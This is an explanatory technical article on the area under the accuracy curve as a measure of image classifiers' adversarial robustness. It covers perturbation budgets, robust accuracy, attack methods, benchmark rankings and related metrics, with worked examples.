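# The area under the accuracy curve as a measure of adversarial robustness

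## What are perturbation budgets, robust accuracy and the accuracy curve?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually state a classifier's robustness as the percentage of test pictures it still labels correctly when an attacker may change each picture by a set amount. The area under the accuracy curve (AUAC) instead averages the accuracy over a range of amounts, from no change to a chosen maximum.

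### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial examples in computer vision as images that look unchanged to people but deceive a neural network. Outside vision, an attacker can edit malware until a detector accepts it as legitimate software.

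CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives the picture as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An ordinary network with no defence labels 94.78% of the test pictures correctly. If an attacker moves each number in a correctly labelled picture of a frog up or down by at most 8, a person would still see the same frog, but the network gives it another label. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists the same network with an accuracy of 0.0% under changes of this size.

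The limit of 8 is a perturbation budget (ε), the largest change that an attacker may make to an input. Software normally rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so papers write this budget as 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker with this budget can change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. At 4/255, the usual budget for the much larger ImageNet collection, the range is 116 to 124.

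A budget also needs a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change to the whole picture. Four are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that change, by however much.

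The choice of norm greatly affects which attacks a budget allows. Moving every value in the frog picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, an ℓ2 size of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of about 96. Moving a single value by 0.5, half the full range, gives a size of 0.5 under all three norms. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the usual CIFAR-10 budgets as 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The faint change to the whole picture is therefore allowed only under ℓ∞, while the strong change to one value is allowed under ℓ2 and ℓ1 but far exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

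### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within ε, so an input counts as an error if the model misclassifies it under even one of them.

Robust accuracy can also be defined using each input's minimal perturbation, which is the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, or zero if the model is already wrong. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs whose minimal perturbation is larger than ε. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, whose denominator needs checking. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) counts only the inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack, so a model with 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy has a success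 rate of one third, not the 40% that a reader might expect from subtracting robust accuracy from 100%.

Finding the exact minimal perturbation for a neural network is usually intractable, and so is finding the worst perturbation within a budget. Researchers estimate both with search procedures called attacks, which come in two kinds.

A fixed-budget attack looks for a misclassification within one given budget. The standard example, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point inside the budget and computes how the model's loss, a measure of its error, responds to small changes in each pixel value. It then takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the picture back inside the budget if the step went outside it, and repeats. The older fast gradient sign method takes only one such step.

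For each input, a minimum-norm attack searches without a preset budget for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and returns the size of that change. DeepFool and the method of Carlini and Wagner are early examples.

Both kinds of attack can miss harmful perturbations, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure for the inputs tested. A mathematical proof can give a lower limit for some models. One small network on the RobustBench list has 32.64% accuracy under attack and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points, although its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Most of the listed models have no such proof.

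The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the perturbed pictures. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) credits Madry and colleagues with formulating this as a min-max problem, where an inner search finds the perturbation that raises the loss most and an outer search adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss. Their 2018 model has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy at 8/255 on the leaderboard.

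Adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 8.5 points for ImageNet. A robust model's accuracy curve typically starts lower than an undefended model's and falls more slowly as the budget grows.

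### From minimal perturbations to a curve

The accuracy curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. It is also called a robustness curve, a robustness-perturbation curve or a security evaluation curve. Drawing it requires only the minimal perturbation of each test input. Suppose ten test pictures have minimal perturbations of 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 14, in units of 1/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. Counting the pictures whose minimal perturbation exceeds each budget gives the following values.

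| Budget (in 1/255) | Pictures still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| 4 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 6 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 8 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 10 | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 12 | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 14 | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The curve starts at the clean accuracy, which is 90% here because the model misclassifies one picture even without a perturbation. The curve then drops by ten percentage points at the minimal perturbation of each remaining picture, and by twenty at 5, where there are two pictures. With the 10,000 pictures of the CIFAR-10 test set, each picture accounts for a drop of only 0.01 percentage points, so the curve looks smooth.

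An exact accuracy curve can never rise as the budget grows. Every perturbation allowed within a budget of 4/255 is also allowed within 8/255, so a picture that can be misclassified at the smaller budget can also be misclassified at the larger one. A measured curve also never rises if it is computed from one list of minimal perturbations. It may rise if a separate fixed-budget attack is run at each budget, because the search at 8/255 may miss a perturbation that the search at 4/255 found.

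Minimum-norm attacks suit the curve well because one result per picture covers every budget. For fixed-budget attacks, Dong and colleagues used a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded on each picture.

### Ranking models at one budget

Current evaluations mostly use one point on this curve. RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy at a fixed budget for each dataset and norm. The standard attack is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no user tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximize different losses. The others are the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which searches for small perturbations, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

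The attacks run in sequence, each on the pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. In the documentation for the *RobustBench* software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures with a model from 2019. The model classifies 46 of them correctly before any attack. The first PGD version makes it misclassify 19 of those and the second makes it misclassify one more, which leaves 26 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%. A plain PGD attack on the same 50 pictures gave 58%. The complete AutoAttack evaluation of the model gives 59.53%, so the 50-picture sample illustrates the procedure but is too small for a reliable estimate of robust accuracy.

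Croce and colleagues also restrict the benchmark to models that have generally non-zero gradients, classify without randomness, and do not run an optimisation loop on each input. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder to carry out without making the model much more robust.

The table summarizes the main rankings as of spring 2026. The model counts come from Bunzel, and the accuracies are for the highest-ranked model in each of the benchmark's own lists.

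| Dataset and norm | Budget | Robust models | Clean accuracy of top model | Robust accuracy of top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model for ℓ∞ dates from 2024, and Bunzel, writing in July 2026, counted no later models in that ranking. The ranking shows what developers have submitted, which may lag behind what they can do.

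The order at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking under ℓ∞ depends on the choice of attack. The second-placed model scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, more than the leader, but only 73.10% against an attack adapted to its design. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known accuracy, while Bunzel ranks them by accuracy against AutoAttack and so names the second-placed model as the most robust. The budget also varies slightly, since seven entries are marked as using 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255.

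For every model, the leaderboard gives two points on the accuracy curve, one at a budget of zero and one at the reference budget. It doesn't show how accuracy falls between them, or how accurate the model is at 12/255 or 16/255.

### Proposals to look at the whole curve

Objections to this practice are older than the leaderboard. Scionis and colleagues trace the advice to report complete curves to a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, to evaluation guidelines that Carlini and colleagues issued in 2019, and to later work by Risse and colleagues. (Biggio and Roli are also among the authors of the 2026 paper.)

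Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) observed in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that the usual definition of robustness contains two somewhat arbitrary choices, the budget and the norm, and proposed treating robustness as a function of the budget. Their robustness curve plots the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified at each budget, so it equals one minus the accuracy curve.

One of their examples, taken from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, shows that accuracy at a single budget can be misleading. The artificial data have one strong feature, always +1 or −1, that usually matches the correct label, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label. A classifier that averages the weak features is very accurate, but an attacker can ruin its accuracy by shifting every feature by a small amount, which reverses those correlations. A classifier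 that uses only the strong feature makes more mistakes on clean data, but its accuracy stays flat until the budget reaches 1, because no smaller change can flip the feature's sign. The averaging classifier is therefore more accurate at a budget of zero but much less accurate over most of the range up to 1.

Göpfert and colleagues proved that changing the norm only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve along the budget axis. When the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. They placed points at the same ℓ2 distance from a parabola and found that the ℓ2 curve changed in a single jump, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves for the same classifier and points changed in several steps. Plotting the whole curve therefore removes the need to pick a budget, but users still have to choose a norm based on the kind of attack they have in mind.

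Later in 2019, Dong and colleagues applied the idea on a larger scale, using accuracy curves as a main way of presenting results for 15 attacks and 16 models. They found that changing the budget could change which of two defences looked more robust, and concluded that a comparison at one setting is weak evidence that either is better.

Sorting 98 percentages gives a ranking, but 98 curves have no natural order once some of them cross. A developer choosing between two models, or a benchmark ranking them, still needs a rule for comparing their curves. Can a single number, such as the area under the curve divided by the length of the budget range, represent the whole curve?

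## What does the area under the accuracy curve measure?

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) proposed the AUAC in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* as a way to compare defended image classifiers. Papers on new defences usually tested them at a single budget, often the one used in training. Bouniot and colleagues objected that a real attacker may use a wide range of budgets, and that some defences do better against small changes and others against large ones. They also thought that a model should keep working fairly well when a change is visible, as long as a person can still recognise the picture. They modelled the AUAC on the area under the ROC curve, which summarises a binary classifier's performance over all its decision thresholds.

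### Definition

Let A(ε) be a classifier's robust accuracy at budget ε. Its AUAC up to a maximum budget ε_max is

AUAC = (1/ε_max) × ∫ A(ε) dε, integrated from ε = 0 to ε = ε_max.

The AUAC is the area under the accuracy curve divided by ε_max, which equals the curve's average height between 0 and ε_max. If ε_max is 16/255, a classifier that stayed 100% accurate up to ε_max would have an area of 16/255, or about 0.063, under its curve. Dividing by ε_max gives an AUAC of 1, the highest possible value. The lowest value, 0, means the classifier gets every test input wrong even without a perturbation. Papers usually give the AUAC as a percentage.

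The 2021 paper misprints its formula for accuracy. The printed formula selects the test pictures whose perturbed copy still receives the correct label and lies within ε of the original. This makes sense for a fixed-budget attack, which returns a perturbed picture whether or not the model misclassifies it. But a successful minimum-norm attack returns only misclassified pictures, so none would meet the condition and the accuracy would be zero at every budget. The text beside the formula instead describes counting the perturbations found below ε. That count is the number of errors, so it has to be subtracted from the number of test pictures. The intended quantity is therefore ordinary robust accuracy, which Scionis and colleagues also compute from minimal perturbations.

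Researchers still use this average, sometimes under another name. Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, call it AURAC and say it is "not a new metric". They average the accuracy of a network that sees each training example only once, over ℓ∞ budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 (about 13/255 to 89/255). Because this range starts above zero, they divide the area by the length of the range, 0.30, and the average excludes accuracy on unperturbed pictures.

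### The area as an average over inputs

The minimal perturbations d₁ to dₙ of the n test inputs are enough to compute the AUAC, without drawing a curve.

1. At any budget ε, input i adds 1/n to robust accuracy if dᵢ is larger than ε, and adds nothing otherwise.
2. As the budget rises from 0, input i keeps adding 1/n until the budget reaches dᵢ. If dᵢ is larger than ε_max, it adds 1/n over the whole range. The input therefore counts over a stretch of budgets whose length is the smaller of dᵢ and ε_max, written min(dᵢ, ε_max).
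3. Summing these stretches over all inputs, and dividing by n and by ε_max, gives

AUAC = (1/n) × Σ min(dᵢ, ε_max)/ε_max.

The AUAC is the mean minimal perturbation as a fraction of ε_max, with every value above ε_max capped at ε_max. For example, if a model has an AUAC of 50% up to ε_max = 16/255, its capped minimal perturbations average 0.5 × 16/255 = 8/255.

Robust accuracy at one budget is also an average over inputs, but each input gets either full credit or none. At a budget of 8/255, inputs with minimal perturbations of 0.1/255 and 7.9/255 both score 0, while an input at 8.1/255 scores 1. In the AUAC, a small change in an input's minimal perturbation changes its score only slightly. With budgets up to 16/255, the same three inputs score about 0.01, 0.49 and 0.51.

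The AUAC can also be interpreted as a probability. Suppose an attacker draws a budget uniformly at random from 0 to ε_max. The AUAC is then the model's average accuracy. For a randomly drawn test input, it is the probability that the input's minimal perturbation exceeds the attacker's budget. For example, an image with a minimal perturbation of 6/255 withstands 6/16, or 37.5%, of the budgets between 0 and 16/255.

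The uniform draw is better understood as a rule for weighting budgets than as a description of real attackers, who are unlikely to choose budgets this way. It gives the budgets between 0 and 1/255 the same total weight as those between 15/255 and 16/255. Someone who expects mostly small perturbations, or mostly large ones, would need different weights.

Medical statisticians use the same identity. *Restricted mean survival time*, a paper on the design of clinical trials, defines the quantity in its title as patients' mean survival time when any time beyond a fixed horizon is counted as the horizon. This equals the area under the survival curve up to the horizon. A survival curve shows the share of patients still alive at each time, so it corresponds to the accuracy curve. The difference between two trial groups' restricted means is the area between their survival curves. Likewise, the difference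 between two classifiers' AUACs is the area between their accuracy curves divided by ε_max. Where the curves cross, one classifier's lead at small budgets offsets the other's lead at large ones.

### An example with five pictures

Suppose a test set has five pictures, with minimal perturbations of 0, 2, 6, 10 and 40 in units of 1/255. The classifier gets the first one wrong without any attack, so its clean accuracy is 80%. The table shows how many percentage points each picture adds to robust accuracy at 8/255 and to the AUAC for two maximum budgets.

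| Minimal perturbation (in 1/255) | Robust accuracy at 8 | AUAC, ε_max = 16 | AUAC, ε_max = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 40% | 42.5% | 32% |

The AUAC of 42.5% is close to the robust accuracy of 40%, but the pictures contribute differently to each. Only the pictures at 10 and 40 contribute to robust accuracy at 8/255, and they contribute equally. In the AUAC up to 16/255, the pictures at 2 and 6 contribute 10 of the 42.5 points, and the picture at 10 gets only partial credit.

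Raising the maximum budget to 30/255 lowers the AUAC by 10.5 points, although the classifier is the same. The pictures at 2, 6 and 10 now cover a smaller fraction of the range and so add fewer points. The picture at 40 still contributes its full 20 points, so its share of the total rises from 47% to 62.5%. An AUAC therefore means little without its maximum budget, and two AUACs with different maximum budgets are not comparable.

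### Limits on the score

Because accuracy never rises as the budget grows, the AUAC cannot exceed the clean accuracy. In the example, the AUAC could not exceed 80% even if the other four minimal perturbations were larger, because the picture whose minimal perturbation is 0 would still add nothing.

The cap at ε_max also limits each input's influence to 1/n. If the last picture's minimal perturbation were 400/255, under a norm that allowed such a value, both AUACs in the table would stay the same, but the ordinary mean of the five minimal perturbations would rise from 11.6/255 to 83.6/255. The cap keeps a few extreme inputs from distorting the score, but it also excludes any improvement beyond ε_max.

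Very different curves can have the same area, as in this example of two imaginary classifiers, P and Q, with a maximum perturbation budget of 16/255. P labels half of the test pictures correctly, and no perturbation within that budget changes that. Q labels all of them correctly, but each picture has a minimal perturbation of 8/255.

| Budget (in 1/255) | Accuracy of P | Accuracy of Q |
|---|---|---|
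| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 0% |
| 12 | 50% | 0% |
| AUAC up to 16 | 50% | 50% |

Q is better against an attacker who can only make changes smaller than 8/255, and P is better against one who can make larger changes, but comparing their AUACs doesn't reveal this because they are equal.

A reader also cannot work out the area from the two accuracies on a leaderboard. RobustBench lists its leading CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy at 8/255. Its AUAC up to 16/255 could be anywhere from 36.9% to 83.7%, depending on how the curve falls between and beyond those two points.

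### Earlier averages of the minimal perturbation

Researchers averaged minimal perturbations long before 2021. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined robustness as the mean size of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's predicted label. Under this definition, a misclassified image can still raise the average, because its wrong label may be hard to change. They note that Szegedy and colleagues had earlier averaged the smallest perturbations that cause a misclassification, which gives a lower figure. The AUAC follows the earlier convention, since an input that is already misclassified has a minimal perturbation of zero.

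If ε_max is at least as large as every minimal perturbation, the cap has no effect and the AUAC is the ordinary mean divided by ε_max. With ε_max at 40/255, the five-picture example has an AUAC of 11.6/40, or 29%. Scionis and colleagues rank defences by an area that is also an ordinary mean. They continue the integral until every model's accuracy has reached zero and don't divide by the budget range, so each model's area equals the mean of the minimal perturbations that their attacks found. They then divide this by the area for an imaginary best defence, which has the largest minimal perturbation that any of the models achieved on each picture. Research on provable defences uses a related measure, the average certified radius, which replaces each minimal perturbation with a distance proven to be safe.

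Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, had already divided a capped mean into two parts. For a chosen budget, adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose prediction an attacker can change within that budget. Adversarial severity is the mean minimal perturbation of those inputs alone, so a smaller value means worse failures. If F and S are the frequency and severity at ε_max, using errors instead of changed predictions, then

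AUAC = 1 − F × (1 − S/ε_max).

In the five-picture example with ε_max at 16/255, four of the five pictures fail within the budget, so F is 80%. Their mean minimal perturbation, S, is 4.5/255. The formula gives 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 4.5/16), which is again 42.5%. Bastani and colleagues considered frequency the more important statistic in most cases and used severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. The AUAC combines the two, so a network that fails more often can still score higher if larger perturbations are needed to make it fail.

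Other researchers preferred the median minimal perturbation. This is the budget at which accuracy has fallen to 50%, so it doesn't require a maximum budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends either the mean or the median distance as the most useful single number for attacks without a fixed budget.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) assigned a distance of zero to pictures that the model already misclassified and an infinite distance to failed attacks. A single infinite distance makes the mean infinite, so they used the median. The AUAC avoids this problem by counting an infinite distance as ε_max.

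Schott and colleagues' results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show why they distrusted a single budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 pixel scale, Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 88% accurate, compared with 77% for Schott and colleagues' Binary ABS model. But the median minimal perturbation was 0.34 for the adversarially trained network and 0.44 for Binary ABS. Madry and colleagues had trained their network for a budget of exactly 0.3, and a test at 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS.

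The median depends on only one point of the curve, so it can miss differences elsewhere. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) reports medians for many versions of a CIFAR-10 network under the ℓ2 norm. A version with an extra layer to limit its output scores, but no adversarial training, had a median of 0.34. An adversarially trained version without that layer had a median of 0.30. At a budget of 0.1, however, the version with the higher median misclassified 24.0% of the pictures and the other only 13.5%. An area over a range that included 0.1 would have partly reflected this gap. The median is also zero for any model whose clean accuracy is below 50%, whatever the rest of its curve looks like.

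### The 2021 comparison

Bouniot and colleagues introduced the AUAC together with a defence of their own, and used it to compare five ways of training a network:

- Standard training uses only unperturbed pictures.
- Madry training is the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, which uses only adversarial examples.
- Mixed training uses batches that contain both unperturbed pictures and adversarial examples.
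- Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation (ATDA) adds penalties to mixed training that push the network's outputs for the two kinds of picture towards the same mean and covariance.
- Sinkhorn Adversarial Training (SAT), the new defence, trains on adversarial examples and adds a penalty for the distance between the whole distributions of outputs, based on the lowest cost of moving one distribution onto the other.

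In the main comparison, Bouniot and colleagues trained a WideResNet 28-10, a type of image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with each method. The four defences used seven-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 during training, and the evaluation used ten-step PGD at budgets from 0 upwards. They set ε_max at 16/255 because they judged that larger perturbations become visible to people. They also reported results for 30/255 and for a minimum-norm attack.

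| Training method | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | AUAC up to 16/255 | Capped mean minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 49.31% | 51.93% | 8.3/255 |
| Madry | 46.26% | 49.37% | 7.9/255 |
| Mixed | 46.46% | 49.27% | 7.9/255 |
| ATDA | 42.1% | 46.19% | 7.4/255 |
| Standard | 0.02% | 8.8% | 1.4/255 |

The last column is the AUAC multiplied by 16/255. In these units, SAT's lead of 2.56 percentage points over Madry training is about 0.4/255 per picture. The standard network has an AUAC of 8.8%, even though it classifies almost no pictures correctly at 8/255, because it still gets many right at budgets close to zero.

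For the four defences, the AUAC is only 2.6 to 4.1 points higher than robust accuracy at 8/255. That budget is the midpoint of the range, and if a curve falls in a straight line, its height at the midpoint equals its average height. The AUAC adds the most information to robust accuracy at 8/255 when a curve bends sharply or two curves cross.

The accuracy curves crossed when Bouniot and colleagues varied σ, a setting that controls how closely SAT's penalty follows the exact transport cost. They used CIFAR-100, which has pictures in 100 classes. At a budget of 2/255, SAT's accuracy was 47.09% with σ at 100 and 42.46% with σ at 1. At 8/255, it was 24.02% with σ at 100 and 28.77% with σ at 1. The AUAC up to 16/255 was 27.59% with σ at 100 and 29.69% with σ at 1, so the lower setting's advantage at larger budgets outweighed its loss at smaller ones.

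The evidence that SAT was the better defence is weaker than it looks in the main table. The SAT network trained for 400 passes through the data and the others for 200, although Bouniot and colleagues state that all had converged. On the smaller ResNet-20 network, SAT and Madry training were practically tied on CIFAR-10, with AUACs of 44.26% and 44.18%. On CIFAR-100, SAT scored 29.69% with the best of five values of σ, and ATDA scored 28.59%. With the next-best value, SAT scored 28.55%, slightly below ATDA.

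## Should accuracy on unperturbed inputs count towards robustness?

A classifier's AUAC depends on its clean accuracy, where the accuracy curve starts, and on how quickly the curve falls as perturbations grow. A low AUAC can therefore mean that the classifier makes many mistakes without any attack, or that small perturbations are enough to fool it.

In one comparison by Bouniot and colleagues on CIFAR-100, their defence SAT held up well against large perturbations, but its AUAC up to 16/255 was 29.71%, below the 30.82% of the rival method ATDA. They put this down to SAT's lower accuracy at small budgets. They still considered it useful to combine accuracy at small and large budgets in one measure, because it could help a developer choose a training budget that balances clean accuracy against accuracy under large perturbations.

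Cinà and colleagues object that the area depends on clean accuracy and so cannot fairly compare models whose clean accuracies differ. Their aim was to rank attacks, and a model's errors on unperturbed inputs are irrelevant to that.

Some researchers have left clean accuracy in the score, while others have divided by it, subtracted the accuracy of a naive classifier, or reported clean accuracy separately. The choice can change which of two models ranks as more robust.

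### Dividing by clean accuracy

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to know whether some kinds of picture, or some tasks, make networks more fragile than others. Networks recognise handwritten digits more accurately than they recognise objects, so a plain area would favour the digit networks from the start. They therefore divided the area by the accuracy at the lowest budget:

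R = 1/(A(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀)) × ∫ A(ε) dε, integrated from ε = ε₀ to ε = ε₁.

When the range starts at zero, R is the AUAC divided by clean accuracy. Inputs misclassified without any perturbation add nothing to the area, so R is also the AUAC computed on the correctly classified inputs alone. The earlier example, with minimal perturbations of 0, 2, 6, 10 and 40 (in 1/255), had an AUAC of 42.5% up to 16/255 and a clean accuracy of 80%, so its R is 42.5/80, or 53.1%.

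Kunhardt and colleagues compared MNIST with CIFAR-10 using LeNet (a small convolutional network), the much deeper ResNet50, and a network with a single hidden layer. They trained 20 networks of each architecture on each dataset, using the same 20 sets of starting weights for both datasets, and enlarged the MNIST digits to the format of CIFAR-10 pictures. They then attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method at nine ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3 (about 77/255) and estimated the area under the accuracy curve by joining the measured accuracies with straight lines. The table gives the mean R at the end of training.

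| Architecture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 52.1% | 9.7% |
| ResNet50 | 57.2% | 13.9% |
| One hidden layer | 31.3% | 3.4% |

The MNIST networks were more robust in all three cases. To separate the effect of the pictures from that of the task, Kunhardt and colleagues blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 picture in equal parts and trained networks to classify either the digit or the object. ResNet50 had an R of 29.6% when it classified the digit and 8.4% when it classified the object, so the task affected robustness even with the same kind of pictures. The pictures also had an effect, since the same architecture reached 57.2% on plain digits.

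Dividing the AUAC by clean accuracy did not produce the main finding, since it slightly narrowed the gap between the two datasets. ResNet50 had a clean accuracy of about 99% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, so its AUACs before the division were roughly 57% and 11%. The one-step attack is a more serious weakness. Kunhardt and colleagues acknowledge that it is weak, but argue that it was enough because they were not proposing a defence. It may still have overstated accuracy by different amounts on the two datasets.

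Kunhardt and colleagues also warn that R can mislead when tasks have different chance levels. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so guessing gives about 10% accuracy on either. But suppose a two-class model and a ten-class model both have 90% clean accuracy, and even the smallest perturbation reduces both to guessing. R would be about 56% for the two-class model and 11% for the ten-class model, although both have lost all their accuracy above chance. For such comparisons, they suggest replacing the proportion of correct answers with d′, a measure from signal detection theory.

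### Counting only accuracy above chance

Chance levels are also a problem within a single dataset. A classifier that ignores the picture and always answers "frog" is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, because the dataset has ten equally common classes. No perturbation can change its answer, so its accuracy curve is flat and its AUAC is 10% at any maximum budget.

The undefended WideResNet 28-10 in Bouniot and colleagues' main comparison had an AUAC of 8.8% up to 16/255 and 4.69% up to 30/255. Both scores are below chance, so by this measure a classifier that has learned nothing is more robust than the trained network. The trained network can score below chance because the attacker picks a harmful perturbation for each picture separately, which can push accuracy to zero.

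The problem depends on the attack and on the number of classes. Against a minimum-norm attack, the undefended network scored 11.23% up to 16/255 and 6.00% up to 30/255, so the constant classifier scored higher only over the longer range. On CIFAR-100, a constant answer scores 1%, below the undefended network's 6.03% and 3.22% under PGD.

Dividing by clean accuracy makes the problem worse. The constant classifier has an AUAC of 10% and a clean accuracy of 10%, so its R is 100%, the highest possible score.

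Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, had already proposed a measure that avoids this. Their accuracy-robustness area (ARA) counts only the part of the curve above the accuracy N of a naive classifier:

ARA = ∫ max(A(ε) − N, 0) dε, integrated from ε = 0 with no upper limit.

A constant classifier has an ARA of zero, while an undefended ResNet-44 had a small but positive ARA of 0.0013 on CIFAR-10. The cut-off at N is essential, because subtracting 10 percentage points from the AUAC without it would leave the constant classifier at zero and put the undefended WideResNet at −1.2% up to 16/255, so the constant classifier would still score higher.

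Woods and colleagues set no maximum budget because they considered any limit arbitrary. Their ARA is therefore a perturbation size rather than a percentage, since there is no range to divide by. They measure size as the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values in the image, so that 0 means no change and 1 means a change from all black to all white. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 under ℓ2 is about 0.009 on this scale.

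To compute the ARA, they attacked randomly chosen pictures until they had results for 1,000 that the network initially classified correctly. They recorded a minimal perturbation of zero for each picture it misclassified, so mistakes on unperturbed pictures still lower the score. With 70% clean accuracy, this gives about 1,429 minimal perturbations in total.

If accuracy falls in a straight line from its clean value A to the naive level N at a perturbation size S, the counted area is a triangle, and

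ARA = S(A − N)/2.

Woods and colleagues checked this approximation on two CIFAR-10 networks, with N at 10%.

| Network | A | S | S(A − N)/2 | Reported ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Madry) | 90.9% | 0.03 | 0.0121 | 0.0124 |
| Woods and colleagues' ResNet-44 | 68.4% | 0.07 | 0.0204 | 0.0197 |

The approximation is within 4% of the reported value in both cases. The first ARA is based on figures that Madry supplied privately and that Woods and colleagues extrapolated. When they trained a similar ResNet-44 and used their own attack, they obtained an ARA of 0.0104.

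Their own network has a 59% larger ARA than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, although it makes more than three times as many mistakes on unperturbed images. The two accuracy curves cross at a perturbation size of about 0.013. At the usual budget of 0.009, the ResNet-50 is still more accurate, but their network has the larger ARA because it keeps some accuracy against much larger perturbations. Subtracting chance accuracy removes the credit for guessing, but a model can still make up for poor accuracy on unperturbed images by keeping some accuracy against large perturbations.

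*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) criticises the ARA for counting all accuracy above a naive baseline, regardless of the planned application. A ten-class medical classifier with 15% accuracy would still add to its ARA, although no hospital could use it.

### Two studies from 2026

Cairns and colleagues report areas in both forms for Fuzzy ARTMAP, the network that sees each training example only once. Their main tables give a conditional area, which they measure on 1,000 test pictures that the network classifies correctly before the attack. They did this partly to save computing time, since some of the networks store more than 200,000 categories, and partly to keep ordinary mistakes separate from successful attacks. In an appendix they multiply each conditional area by clean accuracy to get an unconditional area, which counts all test pictures:

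unconditional area = clean accuracy × conditional area.

The conditional and unconditional areas can differ a great deal. On EMNIST-Letters, a collection of handwritten letters, the best defence had a conditional area of 39.8% and an unconditional area of 32.1%. A reader who compared the conditional area with another paper's AUAC would overstate the defence by almost eight percentage points, even if both papers used the same budgets.

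Cairns and colleagues conclude that their main rankings don't depend on the choice, and their tables support this. On each of the four datasets, the same training method ranks first by either area. This holds for attacks that use the network's own internals and for attacks prepared on a different network.

Further down the ranking, two methods swap places on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Selective training uses only the adversarial examples that fool the current network. Separation-aware training uses all of them and is designed to keep different classes apart.

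| Attack on Fashion-MNIST | Area | Selective (online) | Separation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the network's internals | Conditional | 34.8% | 34.7% |
| Uses the network's internals | Unconditional | 28.2% | 28.8% |
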